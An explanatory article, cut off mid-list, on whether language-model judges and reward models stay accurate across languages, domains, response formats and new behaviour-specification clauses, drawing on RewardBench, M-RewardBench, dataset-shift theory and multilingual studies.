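# Does a language-model judge stay accurate in other languages, domains and response formats, and on new specification clauses?

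## What judge accuracy is and how it is measured

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to read another model's response and return a verdict or a score. Developers use judges to compare versions of a system and to check whether an assistant follows its rules. Judges make mistakes, so researchers compare the judges' verdicts with trusted labels and report how often the two match. Most of this checking happens in English. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) observed the same of reward models, which are closely related to judges.

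Suppose a judge picks the better of two English chat replies 95 times in 100. A hospital in Chennai sets up a medical assistant that answers in Tamil, and the developer adds a rule that the assistant must tell patients when a symptom calls for a same-day visit. The developer shows the judge one Tamil answer at a time and asks whether it obeys the rule. The judge may do this well, but the 95% was measured in a different language, on a different subject, and with a different kind of question and standard of correctness. The developer has no obvious way to convert it into an error rate for the hospital.

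### Judges and reward models

Developers train a reward model to give higher numerical scores to the responses people prefer. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an optimiser adjusts a language model until the model's responses earn high scores. The word *grader* covers judges, reward models and guardrail classifiers, which screen responses for banned content.

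Gureja and colleagues sort reward models into three types, according to where the number comes from.

- **Classifier.** The developer takes a language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The training data are pairs in which people chose one response over another. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first response:

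$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

- **Implicit.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate scorer. A reward still falls out of the result: $\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a fixed constant. A response scores well if training made it more probable.

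- **Generative.** A language model reads the responses and writes its judgement as text. In a variant that Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe, the model answers whether a response is good, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" becomes the reward. A judge that supplies rewards for training is a generative reward model; the two names refer to the same system in different jobs.

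The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a classifier reward model has no built-in score at which an answer becomes acceptable. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict from it has to choose a cut-off.

The type of reward model also affects how well accuracy holds up on unfamiliar text. Razin and colleagues trained classifier and implicit reward models from the same six language models, of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same data. The implicit models tended to do worse on paraphrases or translations of the kind of response they were trained on, but about as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues attribute this to implicit models relying more heavily on the particular words in a response.

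### RewardBench and its successors

A meta-evaluation benchmark is a set of responses with trusted labels, which researchers use to measure how often a grader is right. Test sets from preference training make poor benchmarks because the people who labelled them disagreed so often that accuracy tops out between 60% and 70%, according to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). RewardBench instead uses pairs in which one response is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a factual error in the other.

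RewardBench's core holds 2,985 triples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one:

- Chat (358 triples) mostly pairs a strong model's reply with a weaker model's, or a highly rated reply with a poorly rated one.
- Chat Hard (456) includes rejected replies that look polished but answer a slightly different question.
- Safety (740) includes dangerous requests, where the chosen response is a refusal, and harmless requests containing alarming words, where the chosen response is an answer.
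- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code against buggy code in six programming languages, and correct mathematical solutions against flawed ones.

The grader scores the two responses separately and wins the triple if the chosen one scores higher. (Lambert and colleagues also averaged in older preference test sets, at half weight, because those sets were noisy.)

Their results show that models with the same score on easy pairs can differ widely on hard ones, even without a change of language. Two reward models, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and Starling-RM-34B, both scored 96.9% on Chat. On Chat Hard, the first scored 76.8% and the second 57.2%, not far above guessing.

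Researchers have since built several replacements. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, lists RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small changes in content and resistance to stylistic bias, and RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when a language model was trained on their rewards. It then introduced PPE, a larger benchmark with 18,593 prompts.

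*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the direct successor to RewardBench, contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. It covers mathematics and safety again with new data, replaces Chat Hard with a test of whether replies stay on topic, and adds factuality, precise instruction following, and questions with several equally good answers. Outside that last group, the grader must pick the one correct response from four. Scores average about 20 points lower than on the original. Part of that drop would occur even if the content were no harder, because the grader now has to rule out three wrong responses instead of one.

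Precise instruction following is the domain closest to grading against a rule. Each prompt carries an added constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and a small program determines which responses satisfy it. Malik and colleagues found this domain unusually hard for models of mid-2025. As a judge, Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5% on safety but 41.9% on precise instruction following, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.1% and 61.9%. Newer judges may well do better, but high accuracy on safety did not guarantee high accuracy on an arbitrary constraint. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports judges' results on both this benchmark and the original, which is still in use.

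### The measures

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the correct response, with a tie counting as half. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right, ties on 10 and gets 10 wrong, its pairwise accuracy is 85%. Guessing yields 50% on pairs but 25% on a four-way choice, so a score of 60% is better on a four-way choice than on pairs.

**Pointwise accuracy** is the share of single responses on which the grader's verdict matches the trusted label. It is the relevant measure when, for example, a hospital needs to know whether one answer from its assistant complies. Accuracy on pairs does not show that a grader can judge this, because both replies in a pair can break a rule, and the grader can correctly prefer the one with the milder violation without recognising that it breaks the rule.

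An example with made-up numbers shows how this measure relates to the others. A judge grades 200 responses, of which 40 violate a rule and 160 comply. It flags 30 of the violations and passes 144 of the compliant responses.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of responses that really are violations | 40/200 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | Share of real violations the judge flags | 30/40 = 75% |
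| Specificity | Share of compliant responses the judge passes | 144/160 = 90% |
| Pointwise accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the label | 174/200 = 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement corrected for chance | 0.62 |

A judge that passes everything would score 80%, only 7 points below the 87%, with perfect specificity and zero sensitivity. That score depends on prevalence, so pointwise accuracy has no fixed chance level like the 50% for pairs. Prevalence also affects how many of a judge's flags are false alarms.

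**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the example, the labels mark 20% of responses as violations and the judge flags 23%. Two raters flagging responses at random at those rates would agree on $0.20 \times 0.23 + 0.80 \times 0.77 = 66.2\%$ of responses. The judge and the labels agree on 87%, which gives a kappa of $(0.87 - 0.662)/(1 - 0.662) = 0.62$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that passes everything.

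Kappa measures agreement between two raters, whether or not either is right. Gureja and colleagues, for instance, use it to compare a reward model's choices on English items with its choices on translations of those items. A model that made identical mistakes in both languages would score a perfect 1. A judge's kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rater the judge was compared with.

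### What a clause is

A behaviour specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI system should act, and a clause is one rule in it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Many clauses in the *Model Spec* come with sample replies that follow the rule and sample replies that break it.

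Under one clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should usually refuse in a single sentence that briefly apologizes and says it can't help. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit that used this clause, describes it as straightforward to evaluate. A reader can check the length at a glance, but the clause also forbids preaching, which can't be checked by counting sentences. In OpenAI's own examples, "Sorry, I can't do that" is acceptable and "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" is not, because its tone might seem judgmental, though both are one sentence long.

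Under another clause, "Be rationally optimistic", the assistant should usually sound hopeful, but its optimism has to rest on reason and on what is practical. In the example, a user has been drawing for some time and is still bad at faces. A reply that suggests exercises complies, but one that tells the user they are probably better than they think violates the clause because it is too optimistic to help. The grader has to decide whether the encouragement is warranted, because surface features don't distinguish the two replies.

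Developers and auditors use models as judges because no formula can measure adherence to a specification. A program can count the sentences in a refusal, but it can't reliably tell whether the refusal is preachy. Ahmed and colleagues used a judge because they lacked an objective measure of adherence. The volume of judgements is another reason to use models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI test suite of 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. That makes 2,980 judgements for each of the six systems tested.

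Specifications also change. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had rewritten the optimism clause, adding a passage on humanity's history of innovation and dropping an explicit warning against false hope. A person who had labelled responses under the April wording would have to recheck some of them.

### Four things that can change

The Tamil hospital differs from the English chat pairs in four respects, and each can vary without the others.

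- **Language.** The judge reads Tamil. Even the 23 languages into which Gureja and colleagues translated RewardBench include Hindi but not Tamil.
- **Domain.** The subject is medicine, where spotting a bad answer may take knowledge that ordinary chat does not.
- **Format.** The judge gives a verdict on one answer instead of choosing between two. In other cases the response itself takes a new form, such as a long document in place of a short reply.
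- **Rule.** The developer's new clause decides which answers are correct.

A transfer gap is a judge's accuracy on the familiar kind of case minus its accuracy on the new kind. A judge that scores 90% pointwise on English answers and 78% on Tamil ones has a gap of 12 points. Both accuracies must use the same measure. If the hospital's judge were right on 80% of single answers, subtracting that from its 95% on pairs would mix a real loss of accuracy with a change of scale.

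Unlike a change of language, domain or response format, a new specification clause brings a new labelling rule, which determines the correct verdict for each response. A careful translation of an English answer into Tamil normally leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and the judge has to reach it in a less familiar language. But a new clause can make a different verdict correct for the same response. For example, suppose a response refuses a dangerous request and spends three paragraphs explaining why the request is wrong. In a RewardBench safety pair, it is the correct choice over a harmful answer, but it violates OpenAI's refusal clause.

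## Why accuracy can change between one kind of case and another

A judge can stay the same while its accuracy changes, because accuracy also depends on which responses the judge reads and which verdicts count as correct. Statisticians describe a setting by how often each combination of a response $x$ and a correct verdict $y$ occurs. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new conditions, defines dataset shift as any difference in those frequencies between an old setting and a new one. The settings can differ in the responses, in how common violations are, or in the labelling rule.

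### Inputs, prevalence and the labelling rule

In a covariate shift, or change in the inputs, the judge reads different responses, but the correct verdict on any given response stays the same. Translation is normally a shift of this kind, and so is reformatting, unless the clause is about form. For example, splitting a one-sentence refusal into four bullet points would breach OpenAI's refusal clause.

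A new domain also changes the inputs, and it may require knowledge that the judge lacks. Suppose the hospital's assistant tells a patient with one swollen calf after a long flight to rest at home for a few days. The hospital's rule requires the assistant to say when a symptom needs a same-day visit. The judge can recognize the violation only if it knows that a swollen calf can be a sign of a blood clot. Without that knowledge, it could pass the answer even if it reads Tamil perfectly and understands the rule.

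A judge's inputs can change even when users' questions stay the same, because developers replace the models that answer them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes cases where a new model answers the same prompts in a different style or at greater length, and the judge's biases then distort its scores in a new way. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies the same problem in judges trained on the output of older models.

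When prevalence changes, which is called prior probability shift, violations become rarer or more common, but violations and compliant responses each look the same as before.

A new clause changes the labelling rule, and this kind of change is known as concept shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports that a review of the terminology by Moreno-Torres and colleagues calls concept shift the hardest type of shift. According to *Shift Happens*, it is hard because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way. Judges are better placed than most classifiers to handle concept shift, because the developer has the new clause in writing and can put it in the judge's prompt.

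### How prevalence changes accuracy

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so it flags 90% of violations and passes 95% of compliant responses. A developer runs it on two sets of 2,000 responses. Half of the first set are violations, as in a deliberately balanced test set. Only 5% of the second set are violations, which is closer to what an assistant that mostly follows its rules would produce.

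| | 50% violations | 5% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Compliant responses flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 900/950 = 94.7% | 90/185 = 48.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 1,850/2,000 = 92.5% | 1,895/2,000 = 94.75% |

Overall accuracy is higher on the second set because it has more compliant responses, which the judge classifies more accurately. But more than half of the judge's flags on that set are false alarms. It flags 9.25% of the responses, although only 5% are violations. A developer can correct this overestimate if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

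A judge that passed everything would score 95% on the second set, higher than the judge in the example. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore argues for measures that don't depend on prevalence, such as Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The judge in the example has a J of 0.85 on both sets, while a judge that passes everything has a J of 0. Pairwise benchmarks don't reveal this problem because every pair is built to contain one better reply.

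The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but they may not. People who build a test set often write blatant violations, whereas a well-trained assistant's remaining violations may be subtle. The inputs would then have changed as well as the prevalence, and the judge would miss more violations. Sensitivity can be far below 0.90 in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges of AI agents that handle transactions, reported a sensitivity of about 0.2, counting patterns of failure rather than single turns.

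Unlabelled responses aren't enough to tell which kind of change has happened. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, covariate shift and prior probability shift can't be distinguished from data alone. If the flag rate at the hospital doubles, the assistant may be breaking the rule twice as often, or patients may have started asking about things the judge gets wrong more often. Someone has to label some of the new responses to find out.

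### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting will do well in another, such as a spam filter that moves from one group of users to a new user. Their answer is an upper limit on the error in the new setting:

$$e_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; e_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

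Here $h$ is the grader, treated as a fixed rule that assigns a verdict to each response, and $e$ is the share of its verdicts that are wrong. (The full version has one more term, for the error in estimating $d$ from a sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

The quantity $d$ measures how different the old and new responses look to graders from the family that $h$ belongs to. Any two graders in this family disagree with each other at some rate on old responses and at some rate on new ones. The largest difference between those two rates, over all possible pairs of graders, is half of $d$. Estimating $d$ requires no labels. In their experiments, Ben-David and colleagues roughly approximated it by training a classifier to tell old texts from new ones and measuring how well it did.

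The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error, $e_{\text{old}}(h') + e_{\text{new}}(h')$, that any single grader $h'$ in the family can achieve in the two settings.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best single rule. Whenever $h$ gets a new response wrong, either $h^*$ gets it wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree on new responses at a rate at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ above their rate on old ones. On old responses, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $e_{\text{old}}(h) + e_{\text{old}}(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

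If the old error is 5%, $d$ is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 2%, the new error is at most 12%. Now suppose the responses stay the same, so $d$ is zero, but a new clause reverses the correct verdict on 30% of them. Any fixed rule is wrong about each of those responses under one clause or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 30%. If a grader was 95% accurate under the old clause, the highest accuracy the bound can guarantee under the new one is 65%.

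Nobody can compute $\lambda$ without labels from the new setting, because one of its two terms is an error rate in that setting. Ben-David and colleagues point out that with enough such labels there would be no need to adapt the old classifier. They tested their ideas by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible. That was reasonable, because reviewers use much of the same vocabulary to praise different products. Classifiers trained on more distant product types did make more errors, as the theory suggests. But the bound was too high to be useful for some products. When the old setting was books or DVDs and the new one was clothing, the distance term alone was well above 50%.

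A developer might object that a prompted judge is not a fixed rule, because it is given the clause and can change its verdicts when the clause changes. This is a good objection, but the theory still applies if we count the clause as part of the input. The task is then always to decide whether the response obeys the given clause. Only the input changes between clauses, so a single rule could be accurate under all of them.

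This makes success more plausible but not certain. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that an unchanged labelling rule does not guarantee success, even if the old and new inputs also look alike. In their example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The old setting contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new setting only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point has two labels, so the labelling rule hasn't changed. The two sets are so finely interleaved that a classifier that cuts the line at one place can barely separate them. Yet the cut that labels every odd point correctly is wrong on nearly all the even ones.

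They generalised this to any learning method that sees labels only from the old setting. For each method, there is some labelling under which it has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new cases. This worst-case result doesn't imply that judges usually fail on new clauses. A guarantee requires a small $\lambda$ as well as similar inputs, and checking $\lambda$ requires labels. Judges' accuracy on an unfamiliar clause therefore has to be measured by experiment.

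### Item difficulty and label noise

The simplest way to test whether a grader's accuracy transfers is to compare its accuracy on a familiar benchmark and an unfamiliar one. This can mislead, because the difference also depends on how hard each benchmark's items are and how many of its labels are wrong.

A judge that is equally good in two languages can still score lower in one if the test set for that language has more hard pairs. Suppose a judge gets 95% of easy pairs right and 75% of hard ones in both English and Tamil. If 80% of the English pairs are easy but only 40% of the Tamil pairs are, it scores 91% in English and 83% in Tamil.

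Wrong labels have a similar effect. If a judge picks the better response in 90% of pairs, and 5% of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to its own mistakes, its measured accuracy is $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 86\%$. The second product counts the pairs where the judge and the label are both wrong, which are scored as correct. With 20% of the labels wrong, measured accuracy falls to 74%. Two benchmarks with these label error rates would therefore show a 12-point gap for a judge that is equally accurate on both.

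A raw gap can also be negative. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs from general chat. The models scored 64.6% on held-out chat pairs and 83.0% on the code pairs in RewardBench, a transfer gap of minus 18 points. RewardBench's pairs of correct and buggy programs may be easier to rank, or have cleaner labels, than pairs of chat replies of roughly similar quality. That seems more likely than training on chat having taught the models more about code than about chat.

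Parallel items remove most of the ambiguity. If a grader is tested on the same items in English and in Tamil, the questions, mistakes and labels are identical, so any gap in accuracy must come from the language or the translation. Researchers can also count the verdicts that changed. If a grader goes from right to wrong on 30 of 200 items and from wrong to right on 12, its accuracy has fallen by 9 points. Label noise can't create a gap here, but it can shrink one. With 20% of the labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6 points.

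The method depends on the rewritten item being equivalent to the original. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the responses in 200 chat pairs, once as an English paraphrase, once in French and once in Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid. The other one answered a question with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country, which can't be reworded. A second model, GPT-5 mini, marked 9 of the 400 paraphrases as possibly invalid. The prompts stayed in English, so the translated pairs test French and Spanish answers to English questions rather than conversations entirely in French or Spanish.

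Nothing comparable is possible for a change of domain, because a question about calf pain has no counterpart in algebra. With a new clause, researchers can keep the responses and relabel them, but the new verdicts may be harder to reach or more disputed than the old ones. In either case, researchers can still run two graders on the same items. An item's difficulty then affects both graders, so a large difference between them needs some other explanation.

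### Why implicit reward models depend on wording

Razin and colleagues used that comparison to find out why implicit reward models often do worse than classifier reward models built from the same language model. A classifier computes its score from the language model's hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes the whole text, while an implicit model uses the probabilities of individual tokens (words or pieces of words).

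The theory follows a single training step. Assume for simplicity that training leaves the hidden representations alone. After a classifier trains on one preference pair, the reward of some new response changes in proportion to

$$v_{\text{new}} \cdot (v_{\text{chosen}} - v_{\text{rejected}})$$

where each $v$ is a hidden representation. The reward rises if the new response is more like the chosen one than the rejected one. Since these representations capture meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain even if it has no words in common with it.

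For an implicit model, the change in the new response's reward also depends on which tokens it shares with the chosen response. Training tends to raise the reward where the tokens match but can lower it where they differ, most likely when the two tokens are interchangeable. Training a model to prefer "yes" can therefore lower its reward for "certainly". In a simplified case with one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on responses that were not in its training data, however good its hidden representations are.

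In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained two types of reward model, classifiers and implicit models, to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over replies that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". Both types scored 100% on new statements with the original replies. When the researchers changed the replies to ones like "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the classifiers still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, which is worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned a preference about particular words, and with the new words they almost always preferred disagreement.

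The effects on realistic data were milder. The figures below are averages over six language models, each trained on 2,000 chat pairs.

| Test set | Classifier | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, French responses | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat, Spanish responses | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
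| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The implicit models score lower than the classifiers on every version of the chat pairs, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign of sensitivity to wording. But the implicit models have the smaller transfer gap. Across the three rewritten versions, they lose 4.4 points on average, while the classifiers lose 8.7. The implicit models started closer to 50%, so they had less room to fall, and both types keep roughly two thirds of their advantage over guessing. Razin and colleagues would reply that the original test pairs already contain new wording, so sensitivity to wording had already lowered the implicit models' starting score. That explanation fits their theory, but this table can't confirm it.

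Better evidence comes from models trained on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions. The two types scored about the same on RewardMATH, with 97.1% for classifiers and 97.2% for implicit models. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which are worded differently, the classifiers scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. The classifiers got nearly all of these pairs right, so hard items or bad labels can't explain the implicit models' low score.

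Changes of domain don't follow the same pattern, as the mathematics and code rows of the table show. After training on mathematics instead of chat, both types of model were close to guessing on chat pairs, but on code the implicit models were 74.0% accurate and the other type 60.4%. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models sometimes do better in a new domain.

One experiment ruled out a popular explanation for the weakness of implicit models. An implicit model scores a response by how likely it is to write that response, so it might struggle wherever writing a correct answer is harder than checking one. The experiment used a puzzle of this kind, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models never produced a correct route, but they told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the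 classifiers did.

Generative reward models, the type closest to a judge, behaved much like classifiers. After training on chat, they scored 71.4% on the original pairs, 66.6% on the reworded and translated ones, and 61.6% on mathematics and code. These were small models that answered without reasoning first, so a large judge that is given a written rule and reasons before answering may be less sensitive to wording.

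## Experiments that change the language

Translating an existing benchmark is the cheapest way to get the same items in several languages. In 2024, Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to translate RewardBench into 23 languages. They removed prompts that only make sense in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", and coding tasks that machines translate badly. The result, M-RewardBench, has about 2,870 triples per language.

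A translation can change which response is better, so native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish chose between the two responses in a sample of triples. Their choices matched the original labels 80% to 87% of the time at first, and 94% to 98% after filtering and refinement. The later figures aren't fully independent, because the researchers discussed disagreements with the speakers and updated some labels. This checks the labels, whereas datasets such as MENLO compare the judges with native speakers.

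Every grader did worse on the translations than on the English original. Generative reward models, the type that includes prompted judges, lost 3% on average and 6% at worst. Classifier and implicit reward models each lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst.

The table below shows the average drop by category for the ten best graders. The paper's text gives 5.96% for Chat Hard, but its table gives 5.60% for Chat Hard and 5.96% for Safety, so the figures below follow the paper's table. The last two columns are averages of the paper's rows for individual graders, and they don't exactly match its overall averages.

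| Category | All ten | Seven judges | Three classifier or implicit models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 6.22% | 1.7% | 17.1% |
| Chat Hard | 5.60% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Safety | 5.96% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.26% | 1.6% | 3.4% |

The judges lost very little accuracy on ordinary chat and the most on the trickier pairs in Chat Hard. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, lost 1.8% on Chat and 11.6% on Chat Hard. A developer who tested a judge only on easy translated pairs could conclude that the change of language hardly mattered.

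The graders' English scores correlated at 0.92 with their average scores in the other languages, so graders that did well in English usually did well in the others too. But their scores on the translated items ranged from 53% to 84%, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easier to get.

These models are now old. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and it scored 84.5% on M-RewardBench, about a point above GPT-4 Turbo, the best grader of 2024. Its English score was 88.0%, so a gap of 3.5 points remained. For the larger Qwen3-8B the gap was 2.2 points. (Neither figure is an exact transfer gap, because the English benchmark still contains the prompts that M-RewardBench leaves out.)

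### Accuracy in fourteen languages

M-RewardBench includes neither Tamil nor Swahili. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers both, with much newer models. It tests decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. In a typical query, the model decides which tool to use, what a customer wants or whether a request is harmful.

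The study provides indirect evidence about judges. Decision models resemble guardrail classifiers, and content safety is one of the study's seven task categories. But most of the queries don't involve grading a response, and none requires the model to apply a page of written policy to a long answer.

The study tested 25 of the top 27 open models on the Decision Index leaderboard as of 12 November 2026, each with 26 to 57 billion parameters. The models answered 1,880 English items and 23,746 matched items in 13 other languages. Every model was less accurate in each of the 13 languages than in English, by 3.5 points on average. Confidence, the probability a model gave to the option it chose, fell by only 1.8 points.

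| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Mean of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

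The last column matters to anyone who automatically acts on a model's confident answers and sends the rest to a person. For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted answers were 95% accurate in English. About 85% of English answers cleared it. They then applied the same threshold to the other languages. In Tamil, 80% of answers cleared it, but only 90.0% of those were right, which doubled the error rate among accepted answers from 5% to 10%.

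Setting a new threshold for each language fixes this. Accuracy on the accepted answers averaged 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language and 94.7% with 200. But a threshold strict enough for 95% accuracy in Tamil accepted only 60% of answers, partly because confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong than it was in English. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 89.5% of random pairings in English and 85.3% in Tamil.

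### Differences between tasks and models

The losses varied widely by task. The models lost 9.8 points at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 8.3 on one test of subject knowledge and 6.1 at recognising toxic text. They lost only 0.1 at naming the topic of a passage and 0.6 at telling whether a passage was relevant to a query. If judges behave similarly, they should lose less accuracy after translation on a clause that forbids a subject than on one that forbids a preachy tone. The study did not test this directly.

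Content safety had one of the worst mismatches between accuracy and confidence, with accuracy falling by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. On toxic text that people had translated into Swahili, accuracy fell by 37 points. The models were only 57% accurate on the English version of the toxicity task, so the task was hard, or its labels were disputable, before translation.

An average for a language can also hide two very different groups of models. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points. The other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. No model lost anything close to the average of 7.8. One developer had entries in both groups:

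| Model | Base model | English accuracy | Loss in German | Loss in Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffan-31B-1710 | Gemma 4 | 90.6% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Jeffan-27B-1211 | Qwen3.8 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 15.0 |

The difference in Tamil does not show up in the English or German scores. Across all the models, language accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy loss. The base model accounted for another 34%, mostly because particular base models did badly in particular languages. Differences between models with the same base model accounted for only 3%.

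Leaderboard rank predicted accuracy across the 14 languages moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The equivalent figure on M-RewardBench was 0.89. The two results may be compatible, because the 25 decision models all scored between 87% and 91% in English, so small differences in other languages were enough to reorder them, and the leaderboard uses a different mix of tasks. A developer choosing among several strong judges will also be comparing similar English scores, so those scores will probably be less helpful than the 0.92 from M-RewardBench suggests.

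### The effect of the translator

Parallel items can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation. A bad translation can make an item harder in ways that text written by a speaker of the language would not. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker translation system, graders scored 1% to 3% lower on the same benchmark.

The discrepancy is larger between two studies' Chinese translations of RewardBench. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, translated the benchmark into four languages themselves. GPT-4o scored 72.1% on their Chinese version and 79.8% on M-RewardBench's. The two teams also filtered items differently and may have prompted the judge or averaged the categories differently, so translation may not explain all 7.7 points. Still, the gap is larger than the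 average loss for judges or decision models in either of the studies that tested many models.

Du and colleagues found evidence that better translations do not always give a truer measure of the gap. They took two benchmarks that people had translated from English, one on reading comprehension and one on whether one sentence follows from another, and had a language model translate the same English items. All 25 models then answered the items in English and in both translations.

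| Benchmark | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, 13 languages | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| Whether a sentence follows, 10 languages | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| Reading comprehension, Tamil only | 98.8% | 92.6% | 83.5% |

Accuracy was higher on the language model's translations than on human translations for all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. In Tamil, reading comprehension accuracy fell by 15.3 points with human translations and by 6.2 points with the language model's.

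Du and colleagues suggest that language models translate closely, so the text keeps more of the English and is easier for another model to read. Human translators may depart further from the original wording, as people who write in Tamil do. Some human translations may also contain mistakes or blur the detail that decides the answer, in which case part of the larger loss would be an artefact. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it used only two benchmarks and one translating model. Either way, a developer who has a language model translate an English test set may measure a much smaller gap than they would with a human translation.

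In the same study, accuracy on the safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil, although results were worse in Tamil overall. Translation may also explain this difference, because people translated the Swahili toxicity items and a language model translated the Tamil ones.

Google Translate may have introduced errors that made items harder, and may also have produced English-like text that made them easier, so it's hard to say whether M-RewardBench overstates or understates the gap. Gureja and colleagues did not test human translations.

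### Items built for other languages

A translated test also leaves out difficulties that don't exist in English. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-EVAL*, built a benchmark around some of them. It has five core sets covering 18 languages between them:

- Linguistics asks about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order in the language concerned.
- Language Hallucination pairs a sound answer with a copy into which GPT-4o has inserted words from other languages.
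- Reasoning pairs right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, both written in the language of the question.
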